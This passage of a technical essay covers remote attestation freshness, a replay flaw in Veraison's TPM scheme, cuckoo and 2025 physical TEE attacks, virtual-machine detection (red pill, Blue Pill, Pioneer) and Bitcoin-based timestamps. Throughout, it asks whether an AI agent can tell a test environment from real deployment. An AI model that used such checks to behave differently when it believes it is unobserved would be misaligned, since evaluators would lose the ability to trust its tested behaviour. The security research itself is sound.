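- A Verifier compares the Evidence with the reference values and signs an Attestation Result.
- The hospital is the Relying Party, which decides whether to send the records.

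The server can collect the result from the Verifier and show it to the hospital, as a traveller shows a passport. Or the hospital can pass the Evidence on to the Verifier, as an employer has references checked. In the first case, the hospital also has to consider how old the result is, because somebody may have changed the server since the Verifier issued it.

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that Evidence is fresh. In one, a server with a trustworthy clock can sign the time along with its measurements. The Verifier subtracts the signed time from its own and rejects the Evidence if the difference exceeds a limit, which has to allow for errors in both clocks. The Verifier doesn't need to send a message beforehand. But many trusted execution environments have no clock inside the isolated area and would have to use the host's.

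With a nonce, only the Verifier needs a clock. As with any signed message, the nonce dates only the signature. Suppose a server measures its kernel at 09:00:00, the Verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00, the server signs at 12:00:01, and the Verifier checks the reply at 12:00:02. The signature is at most two seconds old and the measurement is three hours old. If the Verifier trusts the server to report the interval between measuring and signing, it can calculate a limit:

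age of measurement ≤ (time checked − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time measured)

This gives 2 seconds plus 3 hours and 1 second. Each difference comes from a single clock, so the two machines' clocks don't have to agree.

The remaining method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor sends everyone a new value at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes, and each machine includes the latest one in its Evidence. The Verifier accepts the current value and perhaps the one before it, in case a message was delayed. This suits a network of thousands of machines, because the Verifier doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) drafts a standard form for these values.

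An attacker who controls delivery can keep a machine using an old identifier by withholding new ones. Signatures prevent forgery, and numbering can reveal missing or reordered identifiers, but Birkholz and colleagues concede that neither stops an attacker from delaying all of them.

### The gap in Veraison

A nonce helps only if someone compares it with the one in the signed reply. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that Project Veraison, a well-known verifier, left out this comparison. Project Veraison is open-source software that acts as the Verifier in the RATS architecture, with a separate module, or scheme, for each type of Evidence.

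Sokolov was trying to protect records of what AI agents had done. In June 2026 he ran Veraison on a workstation with a software imitation of a TPM, and extended one of the TPM's registers with a hash of the outcome in a sample record. He gave Veraison the resulting register values as its reference. Veraison rated a correct quote "affirming", and correctly rated it "contraindicated" when he substituted a different outcome or changed one byte of the signed data.

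It returned "affirming" for an old quote sent again in a new session, which he had also expected it to reject. The scheme he was using, tpm-enacttrust, checked only the signature and the register values, and both remain correct in a replayed quote. Someone who recorded one good quote could present it long after an intruder had taken over the machine, as long as the key and the reference values stayed the same.

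The mistake did not show in the signed result because Veraison, which created a new nonce for each session, copied that nonce into the result from its own records instead of from the quote. This matters because engineers disagree about who should compare the nonces. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft about attestation in certificate requests, allows the result to contain the nonce from the Evidence for the Relying Party to check. A Relying Party that checked Veraison's copy would find the right nonce every time, even if the quote was a replay.

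Sokolov's repair adds one line that extracts the nonce from the quote and a short rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected the same quote when he resubmitted it in a new one.

He then read the code of four other schemes but didn't run them, so the evidence on them is weaker. The schemes for AMD's SEV-SNP and two Arm systems made the comparison, but parsec-tpm, the other TPM scheme, did not. He also published no result file for a replay against the unrepaired version of tpm-enacttrust, but that version almost certainly didn't make the comparison, since a search of its code for the nonce finds nothing.

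The imitation TPM hardly matters, because the fault was in the Verifier and a real chip's quote would have gone through the same checks. Sokolov's single-author preprint covers only reference code, however, and does not show that any commercial service was vulnerable. He reported the fault to the project on 28 June. In July a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replay. A maintainer approved the change, but it did not include the rule that compares the nonce.

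### After the measurement

If a server loads approved software on 1 December and an intruder exploits a bug on 3 December to change the database program in memory, the server can still produce a valid quote on 4 December, even with a fresh nonce, because the registers still contain the hash of the file that the server loaded.

A hash of a program may also miss much of what determines its behaviour. The measurement of an interpreter, a program that runs scripts, does not cover a script it downloads later. Similarly, the measurement of a language model does not cover the instructions it receives. Bicakci's design for grant evaluation therefore also lets an auditor check the scoring rubric and the prompt template.

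This problem has partial remedies. Linux can measure each program when it starts, even after the machine has booted, and TDX's four extendable registers allow something similar inside a virtual machine. Verifiers can request new quotes often, and owners can restart machines regularly from approved software. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of programs in memory to researchers because it makes the problem much larger. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can always change immediately after it signs, so a Verifier can only choose how long a gap after signing it will accept.

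### Answers from a different machine

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008), Bryan Parno described another weakness. A user sends a computer a nonce to check whether it is safe to type a password there. Malware on the computer forwards the nonce to the attacker's own machine, which has a genuine TPM and clean software, and returns that machine's quote. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, but the quote describes the wrong computer. Parno called this a cuckoo attack. Checking for freshness does not reveal it, because the relayed quote is fresh.

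Measuring the delay does not work well, because a TPM can take most of a second to sign and a network detour adds very little to that. Parno considered a label on the computer's case showing a hash of the TPM's public key, and a special socket connected directly to the TPM. Both require a person who can see or touch the machine.

For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues have the manufacturer issue two certificates with the same serial number, one for the device's identity key and one for its attestation key. The operator uses the identity key to open a secure connection to the router, then checks that the quote comes from a device with that serial number. This prevents a compromised router from passing on another router's quote. But if a thief moves the TPM into a counterfeit router, the counterfeit may be impossible to tell from the original, so Fedorkow and colleagues advise owners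 to protect their equipment physically.

Relays matter a great deal to a customer who needs to know which machine she is dealing with, or where it is, but less to one who only wants some genuine machine to run her program. If she encrypts her data with the public key in the report, whoever relayed the report gets only encrypted text.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a Verifier can accept the keys of particular machines instead of every machine from a manufacturer, because they consider a device on its owner's premises safer than the same model in a stranger's hands. Cloud companies can let customers check the serial number of the machine they were promised. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek and colleagues, 2025) combines a virtual machine's report with a TPM quote and checks that both come from the same physical server in a known provider's data centre. These proposals narrow down where a machine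 is, but companies also rent servers in the same data centres for their tests.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, three groups of researchers showed what a person with physical access to a server could do to these protections.

| Attack | Researchers | What they broke | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | They read and changed data in SGX enclaves, and got a valid SEV-SNP report for an altered virtual machine | Brief physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and equipment costing about $50 |
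| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | They obtained a server's SGX attestation key, which let them sign false reports | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and equipment costing less than $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | They obtained Intel attestation keys, which allow false SGX and TDX reports, and secrets from SEV-SNP virtual machines | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, control of its operating system, and equipment costing less than $1,000 |

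A stolen attestation key does more damage than stolen data because an attacker can use it to sign a report for any software, real or imaginary, and the signature will trace back to Intel. TEE.fail also showed that stolen keys undermine the protection of AI workloads on Nvidia's graphics processors, because customers rely on the CPU's report to decide whether to trust the whole machine.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan to release a fix for TEE.fail. This answer is reasonable for people who rent servers from a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has little to gain from robbing its customers. It is much less reassuring when the server's owner is the suspected attacker. The WireTap group pointed to blockchain networks such as Phala and Secret Network, where strangers may run the servers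 that hold users' secrets.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft, so the attacks add to the case for checking where a machine is. A customer therefore has to trust the company that guards the machine, which remote attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. Attestation still protects the customer from anyone who has only remote access, including a cloud employee with an administrator's password.

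### What a valid report supports

If every check succeeds, the verifier can state the following: *after I created this nonce, someone used a key that the manufacturer had certified for a genuine processor to sign a report that software with this hash had been loaded, with these settings.*

Most people want to conclude more than this, and each further conclusion needs its own assumption. The processor itself signed the report, assuming nobody has extracted the key. The software is still running as loaded, assuming no intruder has changed it since. It does what its users expect, assuming someone competent has reviewed the code behind the hash.

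A machine's report of which software it runs is not evidence of where that software's inputs come from. Bicakci says that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", but he wants it to show which submission the model read. His design therefore records a hash of the applicant's original file, which she can compare with a hash of her own copy. This works because she already knows what she sent. An auditor with the same record cannot tell whether the proposal came from a real scientist or from an employee testing the system.

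The agent of 4 December might ask the company's database server for a report and get a valid one. But a tester can install the same database software on the same model of server, fill it with invented customers and send it scripted orders. The test server is also genuine and has loaded exactly the approved program, so its report contains the same measurement as the report from the company's server.

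## 2004 to 2009: programs that try to detect a simulated machine

The agent could also examine the machine it runs on for signs that it is simulated, without asking anyone for a signed report. In the 2000s, security researchers studied a narrower problem, whether a program can detect from the inside that it is running on a virtual machine. Analysts ran captured malware in virtual machines to observe it, so malware writers wanted their programs to detect the virtual machine and behave harmlessly. Defenders became interested too when researchers showed that an attacker could put a hypervisor underneath a victim's operating system.

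### The red pill and the blue pill

In November 2004, Joanna Rutkowska published a test that she called the red pill, after the pill in *The Matrix* that wakes people from a simulated world. She claimed that one processor instruction could reveal any hypervisor on a Pentium, in an announcement that Polazzo forwarded to a mailing list in *VMWare Detection* (2004). She said she was not the first to discover the trick.

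The processor keeps a table of the code to run when, for example, somebody presses a key. The SIDT instruction reports the table's address, and any program on a Pentium could run it. A hypervisor needs the real table for itself, so it keeps a separate one for each guest (the operating system inside a virtual machine) at an unusual address. The University of Calgary's *Virtual Machine Fingerprinting* compares the guest to someone who wakes up to find that their home is two blocks from where it used to be.

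Quist and Smith considered the test effective on single-processor machines but far from thorough. They credited Tobias Klein with a separate version. The test could also miss a virtual machine. In *When the Red Pill is Hard to Swallow*, Geffner described stepping through malware inside Virtual PC and finding that the instruction returned the same address as on his real computer. An unusual address was good evidence of a virtual machine, but a normal address did not rule one out.

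The test soon became useful to defenders. In March 2006, Rutkowska (2006) pointed out that it could detect SubVirt, a rootkit (malware that hides itself from the operating system) that used a commercial hypervisor. That summer she presented her own rootkit, Blue Pill, which used new features of AMD's processors to move a running operating system into a virtual machine without restarting it.

*Blue Pill Prototype Creates 100% Undetectable Malware* (Naraine, 2006) reported the claim in its title. Rutkowska (2006) was more careful in the slides for *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit*, writing that Blue Pill "should be undetectable in any practical way (when fully implemented)" and listing several of the missing parts as future work.

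One missing part was a defence against timing tests. A hypervisor has to intercept certain instructions, which then take longer. Suppose one of them takes 100 ticks of the processor's counter on real hardware and 2,000 under the hypervisor. Before it returns control to the guest, the hypervisor can set the guest's counter back by 1,900, so the guest still measures 100. But if the guest repeats the instruction ten million times on a 2 GHz processor, the guest's clock will advance only half a second during the ten seconds that pass on a wristwatch.

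Rutkowska knew that a wristwatch could help expose the hypervisor, but she argued that no company would check a thousand computers several times a day with an external stopwatch, and that a detector without one would fail. She also admitted that the hypervisor needed a good way to calculate how much time to subtract. By June 2007, when other researchers publicly challenged her to a contest, she had already conceded that Blue Pill was detectable in a laboratory, according to Errata Security's *The Purple Pill* (2007). She still doubted that anyone could sell a product that would detect it. Her team responded to the challenge with a list of conditions, according to *Virtualization Rootkit Wars* (2007).

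### The cost of hiding a hypervisor

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, argued that a determined program could tell any virtual machine from real hardware. Designers make ordinary software run correctly and fast on virtual machines by departing from real hardware wherever the difference doesn't affect that software. For example, VMware's product always imitated the same old chipset, so a virtual machine could appear to have two AMD Opteron processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel motherboard from the 1990s.

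Better imitations of devices would hide such oddities, but the hypervisor also uses resources, including the processor's small cache of recently used memory addresses, which it shares with the guest. Garfinkel and his co-authors wrote a program that measured the size of this cache twice, the second time while repeatedly causing the hypervisor to run. The cache seemed smaller the second time because the hypervisor had filled some of it. To hide this reliably, the hypervisor would have to pass every memory access through a simulated cache, which would make the guest extremely slow.

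Falsifying the clock does not hide the delay a hypervisor adds, because a program can measure speed without a clock. It can have one processor count simple operations while another repeats an instruction that the hypervisor must intercept. If the first processor usually completes 50 operations for each instruction on the second, and now completes 1,000, something is slowing the second one down. The hypervisor can't easily correct the ratio because the simple operations run without its intervention.

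To get every such ratio right, a hypervisor would have to simulate the whole machine cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 25,000 times, so one simulated day would take about 68 years. Simulators that reproduce only the logic of the hardware were about 10 times slower than real hardware. The more work a hypervisor does to disguise itself locally, the further the machine falls behind any outside clock. Almost any network traffic can serve as such a clock, even small variations in when packets arrive, so the researchers considered full simulation a dead end for a machine connected to a network.

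This argument is strong against the kind of hypervisor it covers, one that hides passively and doesn't alter the guest's code. It leaves out hypervisors that disable the detector, on the grounds that this requires knowing the detector in advance. That exclusion is reasonable for a detector an expert has just written, but much less so for a published test that everyone runs.

Rutkowska and her critics therefore disagreed less than it seemed, and could both be right. She doubted that a mass-market detector could work without an outside clock, while her critics were talking about a skilled opponent with new tests and, preferably, a network connection.

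### A checksum against a stopwatch

Another group had already built a system around the outside clock. SWATT, from 2004, checked the memory of small embedded devices by timing a calculation. In 2005, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, extended the idea to PCs that had no special security hardware. Their aim was to let a trusted outside computer establish that a program was running unaltered on a machine whose operating system might belong to an attacker. The check has three steps:

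1. The verifier notes the time and sends a nonce.
2. The machine runs a function that computes a checksum of the function's own code, reading it in a pseudorandom order that depends on the nonce.
3. The verifier, which has a copy of the function, checks that the answer is correct and that it arrived in time.

If the machine passes, the function hashes the program that the verifier wants to run, sends the hash and starts the program.

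An attacker who has changed the function can keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory and redirect the reads to it. But the attacker can't predict which reads will land on altered code, so redirecting them adds work in every round. The function also mixes the processor's status and the addresses of its own instructions into the checksum, so running it from elsewhere in memory takes extra work too.

The delay per round is tiny, so the verifier asks for enough rounds to make it visible. If the processor runs at c cycles per second, the attacker can save at most a seconds elsewhere, and each round costs him o extra cycles, then the number of rounds n has to satisfy

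n > c × a / o

The best attack that Seshadri and colleagues found added 0.6 cycles per round on a 2.8 GHz processor. They assumed the attacker could save 0.2516 milliseconds, nearly all of it through a hypothetical network connection with no delay. The attack's added time equals that saving after about 1,174,000 rounds. They rounded this up to 1,250,000, then doubled it because network delays vary. With 2,500,000 rounds, the attack adds about 0.54 milliseconds to a computation that takes just under 50 milliseconds.

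The test ran for two hours at each of two places on a local network. No altered function answered in time, but at one of the places 5 of 60 answers from the unaltered function arrived too late. The paper attributes this to a poor estimate of the network delay. A timing margin of about one per cent leaves little room for the delays of a busy network, and even less for those of the Internet.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

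- The verifier knows the exact processor, its clock speed and the speed of its memory, and nobody has replaced or accelerated them.
- The machine gets no outside help. Otherwise it could use a form of cuckoo attack and have a faster computer answer for it. The researchers suggested connecting the verifier directly by cable.
- Nobody can write a faster version of the function. The researchers could not prove this and called it an open problem. They had arranged the instructions partly by trial and error, and in some places they could still add instructions without slowing the function down.
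- The processor has no built-in support for virtual machines. A hypervisor then has to handle each reading of the processor's status in software, which takes time.

In a 2005 blog post, *Pioneer and Virtualization*, a VMware engineer questioned the reasoning behind the last point. VMware's hypervisor replaced one slow instruction, which turns interrupts on, with a few fast ones. On his laptop, a loop containing that instruction took about 9 cycles under VMware, which he guessed was 5 to 10 times faster than on real hardware. A reader replied that Pioneer used such instructions only during setup, and that the instruction it repeated in every round would still be slower under VMware. The engineer agreed, so his example did not break Pioneer. But they agreed that hardware support for virtualization would make an attack by a hypervisor more promising, and AMD's first processors with that support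 went on sale the next year.

Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi's slides on *Conqueror*, a later system of the same type, list hypervisors among the attackers that Pioneer did not account for. The slides also mention other ways around Pioneer that researchers had since found, such as making the processor's separate address caches for code and data hold conflicting entries.

### The attacks of 2009

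Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked software-based attestation of embedded devices with two general methods. The first uses return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already on the device, to let malware leave the inspected memory before the check and reinstall itself afterwards. The second compresses the device's original code to make room for malware while preserving everything the checksum needs. They also devised specific attacks on SWATT and a related family of schemes, tested all the attacks on commercially available sensors, and argued that the weaknesses would be hard to fix.

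The designers disputed some of these findings. The exchange showed how much each timed checksum depends on its designers anticipating the possible attacks, though it did not show that every such checksum must fail. Two of the attackers later worked on a design that adds a small amount of security hardware to cheap devices. In presenting it, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) wrote that the earlier software-only techniques "lack concrete security guarantees".

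Research on timed checks continued for devices with simple, known hardware. *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, adapted these checks to equipment that has to meet strict deadlines, such as factory controllers and medical devices. In SCAtt-man, Surminski, Niesler and colleagues (2023) had a smart speaker send its answers as sound to the owner's phone. The owner is much better placed to check the speaker than a program inside it, because the owner is in the same room and has a separate device.

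### Detecting an imitation and ruling one out

If a program tests its machine and finds something that no real machine would do, it has detected a simulation. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the machine is real, because a simulation could also pass the test.

A clean result is stronger evidence of a real machine when more imitations would have failed the test. Suppose a program initially treats a real machine and an imitation as equally likely, then runs a test that real machines always pass and 90% of imitations fail. A clean result raises the probability that the machine is real from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. After the test becomes well known and hosts correct the flaw it detects, perhaps only 10% of imitations fail. A clean result then raises the probability to only 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The program can't tell from the result which figure applies, because that depends on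 what its host knows.

However many tests a program runs, it cannot rule out a perfect imitation of a real machine. Its behavior depends only on its starting state and its inputs, including every clock reading. If a host supplies exactly the inputs that a real machine would have supplied, the program will reach the same conclusion.

That impossibility result is real, but it assumes that the host can supply those inputs, and the 2007 work examined how hard this can be. If the host leaves the program connected to even one accurate outside clock, the simulation has to keep pace with that clock. This difficulty disappears in a sealed replica, where the host supplies everything the program can observe. The host can slow down the imitation servers along with the imitation machine, so a simulated day that takes a year to run will still look like a day from inside. The host needs enough computing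 time to do this, and it also has to build everything else the program might look at.

For any particular host, then, the argument shifts the computational burden but does not make detection impossible. Hiding a virtual machine from a language-model agent takes the host very little work. The agent usually cannot count processor cycles itself, so it asks a tool to run a timing test and reads the result as text. The host can change one number in that text instead of simulating a processor, which would take 25,000 times the computation.

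Even if the agent of 4 December correctly detects a virtual machine, it learns almost nothing about whether it is in a test, because the company's live database may well run on a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. Garfinkel and colleagues expected virtual machines to become so common in company data centres that avoiding them would no longer be practical for malware.

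## 2008 to 2026: timestamps from public ledgers

A program cannot reliably determine the date by inspecting its own machine, so it needs outside evidence. The timestamping services of the 1990s could provide some, but a sceptic had to rely largely on the company's word for any time between two newspaper advertisements. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) described a payment system that timestamps its transactions without relying on a company. The system keeps Haber and Stornetta's chain of hashes but requires a large amount of computation to produce each new link.

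### Blocks and work

Thousands of computers, called nodes, each check and store Bitcoin's transactions, which come in blocks. The owners of specialised hardware, called miners, compete to add the next block. Every block starts with an 80-byte header, such as this one from block 358,391:

| Field | Bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | 2 |
| Hash of the previous header | 32 | the hash of block 358,390 |
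| Merkle root | 32 | the root of a tree of all the transactions in the block |
| Time | 4 | 15:41:18 UTC on 28 May 2015 |
| Target | 4 | equivalent to a difficulty of about 48.8 billion |
| Nonce | 4 | 4,141,773,410 |

A block is valid only if the hash of its header, read as a number, is below the target. Nobody knows a better way to find such a header than trial and error. The miner changes the nonce, hashes the header and tries again. (This nonce is just a number for the miner to vary. No verifier sends it.) On average, a block takes about

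difficulty × 2^32

attempts, while a node can check the result almost instantly. The successful miner receives new bitcoins, currently 3.125 per block, and the fees from the transactions. Every 2,016 blocks the nodes adjust the difficulty, aiming for one block every ten minutes.

Suppose someone wants to replace a document's hash in a block from last week. The change alters that block's Merkle root and therefore the hash of its header. Because each header contains the hash of the previous one, they have to redo the proof of work for about 1,000 blocks. They then have to overtake the other miners, because nodes follow the chain that took the most work. As long as honest miners have most of the computing power, the attempt will almost certainly fail.

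### How accurate the dates are

The work protects the order of the blocks, but the time in a header is whatever the miner put there, subject to two rules:

- It must be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks.
- It must be no more than two hours ahead of the clock of the node that checks it.

Suppose the last 11 blocks came ten minutes apart with correct times, the latest at 18:20. Their median timestamp is 17:30, so a miner who finds the next block at 18:30 can date it anywhere from 17:30:01 to 20:30.

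A Bitcoin block sometimes has an earlier timestamp than the block before it. According to *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018), this happened in 13,618 of the first 500,000 blocks, or 2.7%, and in about 1,000 cases the difference was more than ten minutes. Often the preceding block's timestamp was the wrong one, because its miner had used a time in the future.

When a block contains a document's hash, a block time that is too early makes the latest-time bound false, while one that is too late only makes it less precise. *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) therefore proposes that the verifier take the latest time among N successive blocks, starting with the one that contains the hash, and add two hours to allow for mistakes such as a badly set clock. If the agent's session log enters a block on 4 December 2026 and the latest time among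 seven blocks is 20:05, the verifier concludes that the log existed by 22:05.

This fails only if dishonest miners find all N blocks. Todd put the chance of that at q^N, where q is their share of the computing power. For seven blocks, the chance is less than 1% even if q is one half. Another contributor, Tom Harding, objected that attackers could build a separate branch and race the honest miners instead of hoping for seven successes in a row. Todd agreed that his formula covers only attackers who are unwilling to lose money on blocks that the network will discard, but added that a verifier whose node follows the chain with the most work would reject the losing branch anyway.

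For everyday purposes, Todd considered a block's time very likely to be right within two or three hours and almost certainly within a day. In *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, however, Szalachowski (2018) argued that miners can shift times almost undetected and that a newcomer who downloads the whole chain has little assurance about any of its timestamps. He proposed using ordinary secure web servers as reference clocks to provide evidence that a miner created a block within a certain period.

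### The time-warp weakness

Miners usually have a financial reason not to let the chain's timestamps fall behind real time. If 2,016 blocks appear to have taken less than two weeks, the difficulty rises and the miners earn less. A flaw in the adjustment lets a majority of miners escape this penalty. Nodes measure each period from its first block to its last, but they ignore the interval between that last block and the first block of the next period.

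Suppose that on 26 November a majority of miners are still dating their blocks 1 October, and they give only the last block of the period its true date. The period seems to have taken eight weeks instead of two, so the difficulty falls to a quarter of its previous value, the largest cut that one adjustment allows. The miners can date the next block 1 October again, because the median date of the previous 11 blocks is still 1 October, and then repeat the process. Poinsot and Corallo (2024) calculate in *BIP 54* that the difficulty could reach its minimum within 38 days. During such an attack, a document from late November could get a timestamp from early October.

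BIP 54 would require the first block of a period to be timestamped no more than two hours before the last block of the previous period, and the last block of a period to be timestamped no earlier than its first. Miners could then no longer set timestamps back to October.

Developers have finished most of the technical work, but Bitcoin's main network does not enforce the rules:

- In February 2026, Poinsot (2026), in *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition*, announced that the rules were running on a test network.
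- In July, Poinsot submitted code for Bitcoin's main software, under the name darosior (2026), in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*. It enabled the rules only on developers' private test chains, and in mid-November it was still waiting for approval.
- Also in July, 42.2% of miners were using a block format compatible with the proposal, according to Bitcoin Park's *TUESDAY, JUL28*. The newsletter pointed out that this was not a vote to activate it.

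The proposal may now have to wait longer. Exame's *Desenvolvedores do Bitcoin prometem medidas de proteção quântica para janeiro de 2027* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 nine developers, including Poinsot and Corallo, declared that their first priority was to protect Bitcoin's signatures against quantum computers. The delay has probably not harmed existing timestamps. When Todd looked at the question in 2016, he knew of no case of miners backdating blocks significantly on a wide scale.

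### OpenTimestamps

Anyone can put a hash into a Bitcoin transaction and pay the fee. OpenTimestamps, which Todd released for public testing in 2016, lets many people share one transaction. The operator of the agent of 4 December could use it on the session log as follows:

1. The client program hashes the log, adds a random value and hashes the result. The servers therefore never see the log's own hash.
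2. An aggregation server puts everything that arrives in the same second into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a calendar server. After about a second, the client has a path to that root and the calendar's promise to get it into Bitcoin.
3. The calendar combines the roots it has received into a larger tree and puts the top hash into one transaction. *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (2016) describes the instruction that makes this possible, OP_RETURN, which lets a transaction carry arbitrary data.
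4. A miner includes the transaction in a block, whose own Merkle tree links it to the header.
5. The client downloads the rest of the path and adds it to the proof, which Todd calls upgrading.
6. A verifier hashes the log, follows the path and compares the result with the Merkle root in the block's header. The verifier gets the header from a Bitcoin node, preferably its own.

Todd demonstrated this with a file containing "Hello World!". Its proof ends in block 358,391, shown in the table above. The last part of the path, from the transaction to the block header, takes 11 hashes.

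Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped the archive's 750 million files in this way. A single tree of that size needs a path of about 30 hashes per file.

A calendar can't forge a date, because the proof depends on a Bitcoin block header, but it can fail to complete the proof. If it shuts down before the client upgrades the proof, the operator may be left with an incomplete path that proves nothing. The client uses two calendars by default to reduce this risk, and operators who need the proof later should upgrade it as soon as they can.

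The finished proof contains the block's number but not its header. Todd left the header out because someone who mined a single false block could fool a verifier who accepted any valid-looking header. That block could then support an unlimited number of false timestamps.

OpenTimestamps does not guarantee order either. The hash of a backup record could reach Bitcoin later than the hash of a database change submitted after it. Someone who needs the exact sequence should link the records to each other first, as in the schemes of the 1990s.

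### Compared with a signed token

| | Token from a time-stamping authority | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a usable proof | One request and reply | A few hours |
| Precision | One second in the earlier example | Two or three hours |
| Price to the user | Set by the authority | Free on the public calendars |
| What the verifier needs | The authority's certificate | A Bitcoin node that is up to date |
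| What the verifier trusts | The authority's honesty, clock and key | An honest majority of mining power |

In one of Todd's examples, he signed a piece of software at 00:10:25, but the Bitcoin block that dated it was timed at 01:07:08, almost 57 minutes later. A signed token would have given a much closer time.

The calendars can offer a free service because their transactions cost little. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), fees in the 2,016 blocks up to 27 November totalled 38.69 bitcoins, or about $1,000 per block at Exame's 3 December price of $52,761. A block usually holds thousands of transactions, so a calendar probably pays less than a dollar for a transaction that covers everybody's documents.

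For a log that may matter in court, the two methods work well together. A token provides a precise time, and the ledger provides a rougher one that remains valid if the authority's key is stolen. A quantum computer that could break today's signatures could also forge old tokens, but the path from a document to a block uses only hashes, which known quantum attacks weaken much less.

### Finer time from Ethereum

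Ethereum, another large public ledger, also used miners at first, and the intervals between its blocks varied. *Time in Blockchain-Based Process Execution* (2020) gives an average of 15.19 seconds over five years, but using that average to calculate the date of block 9,690,267 from its number would have given a date about 12 days off.

In September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake. Participants called validators now deposit money, and they can lose some of it if they sign conflicting blocks. The new system divided time into slots of 12 seconds and assigned one validator to each. A block has to carry the time of its slot:

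time of block = start of the chain + 12 seconds × slot number

The validator can miss its turn, leaving the slot empty, but it cannot choose a different time. Other validators do not vote for a block that arrives late by their own clocks. If most of them are honest and have accurate clocks, the block's timestamp is correct to within seconds, which is far better than Bitcoin's.

The disadvantage is that signing a block takes almost no computation. If a large group of validators withdrew their deposits a year ago but kept their keys, they can now sign a different history from that point on, with no deposits left to lose. This history may look as valid as the real one to someone who has just joined. Newcomers therefore need the hash of a recent block, usually no more than a few weeks old, from a source they trust. That is awkward for a program trying to find out the date, because it has to know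 the date to judge whether the block is recent.

### Using a block to date the present

The uses of the ledger described so far give latest-time bounds. A block's hash can also give an earliest-time bound to any record that contains it, as a newspaper headline does.

Bitcoin's developers used both bounds in November 2026, when they started a new test network called testnet5. *Who Pays to Mine Bitcoin's Play Money?*, from In Bitcoin We Trust, describes how Anthony Towns asked miners to wait for block 975,744 of the main network and put the hash of that block, or a later one, into testnet5's first block, so that nobody could start early. Towns then used OpenTimestamps to tie the finished block to main-network block 975,749. A miner must therefore have made it between those two main-network blocks, a period of about three quarters of an hour at the usual rate.

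A genuine block header dated 4 December 2026 shows that today is no earlier than that, apart from the two hours by which a miner can date a block ahead. A verifier that has never seen the header before can check how much computation went into it, and so how expensive it would be to forge. Random beacons, which publish unpredictable values at regular intervals, can provide the same kind of bound on the date.

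The difficulty since 27 November has been 145.09 trillion, according to BTC Mining Markets. One header therefore takes about

145.09 × 10^12 × 2^32 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 hashes

The mining firm's figures also give a rough cost for forging a block. A miner earns 3.125 bitcoins plus about 0.61% in fees for each block, or roughly $166,000 at the price of 3 December. If miners spend about as much as they earn, the work for each block costs about that much. A forger who already owns the machines gives up the same amount in earnings, since the network would not pay for false blocks.

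| Headers to forge | Hashes | Time using the whole network's power | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 10 minutes | $166,000 |
| 6 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 hour | $1 million |
| 144 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1 day | $24 million |
| 2,016 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2 weeks | $334 million |

A forger with little computing power needs a lot of time to produce blocks. In August 2026, a small group of Bitcoin users split off with their own rules. In Bitcoin We Trust's *8 Hours, 2 Blocks, 0 Survivors* (2026) reports that their chain gained two blocks in eight hours and then stopped. The main chain would normally gain about 48 in that time.

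These costs protect only a verifier that checks more than the last few headers. A forger could take the genuine chain up to 4 December 2026 and add six headers dated March 2027 for about a million dollars. The headers would break no rule, because Bitcoin sets no maximum gap between consecutive timestamps. But a real chain would have gained about 13,000 blocks by March, so a verifier that counts blocks would detect the forgery. Forging all 13,000 at the present difficulty would cost about $2 billion.

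The verifier also has to know roughly how much work to expect. If it knows only Bitcoin's first block, from 2009, a forger can build a false chain from there at the minimum difficulty, with one block for every ten minutes since. A few modern mining machines, together making 10^15 attempts per second, could produce 977,760 such headers in about four seconds. At the current difficulty, the same machines would need almost 20 years to produce one header. Bitcoin's standard software therefore sets a minimum for the chain's total work. Unlike Ethereum's starting point, this figure can be somewhat out of date and still require a forger to do a lot of work.

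### What a host can do without forging anything

A host must forge headers to make the verifier believe that the date is later than it is, but it can make the date seem earlier by withholding the most recent headers. On 4 December, it could pass on the chain only up to 14 November and set the clock to match. Every header would be genuine, and the verifier could correctly conclude that the date was no earlier than 14 November. But the verifier could not tell from those headers that miners had since added about 3,000 more.

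A verifier with a reliable stopwatch might flag a long wait for a new block as suspicious. Blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, so the chance of waiting an hour without one is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. But the host could release old headers at their original intervals, so the chain would seem to be growing normally.

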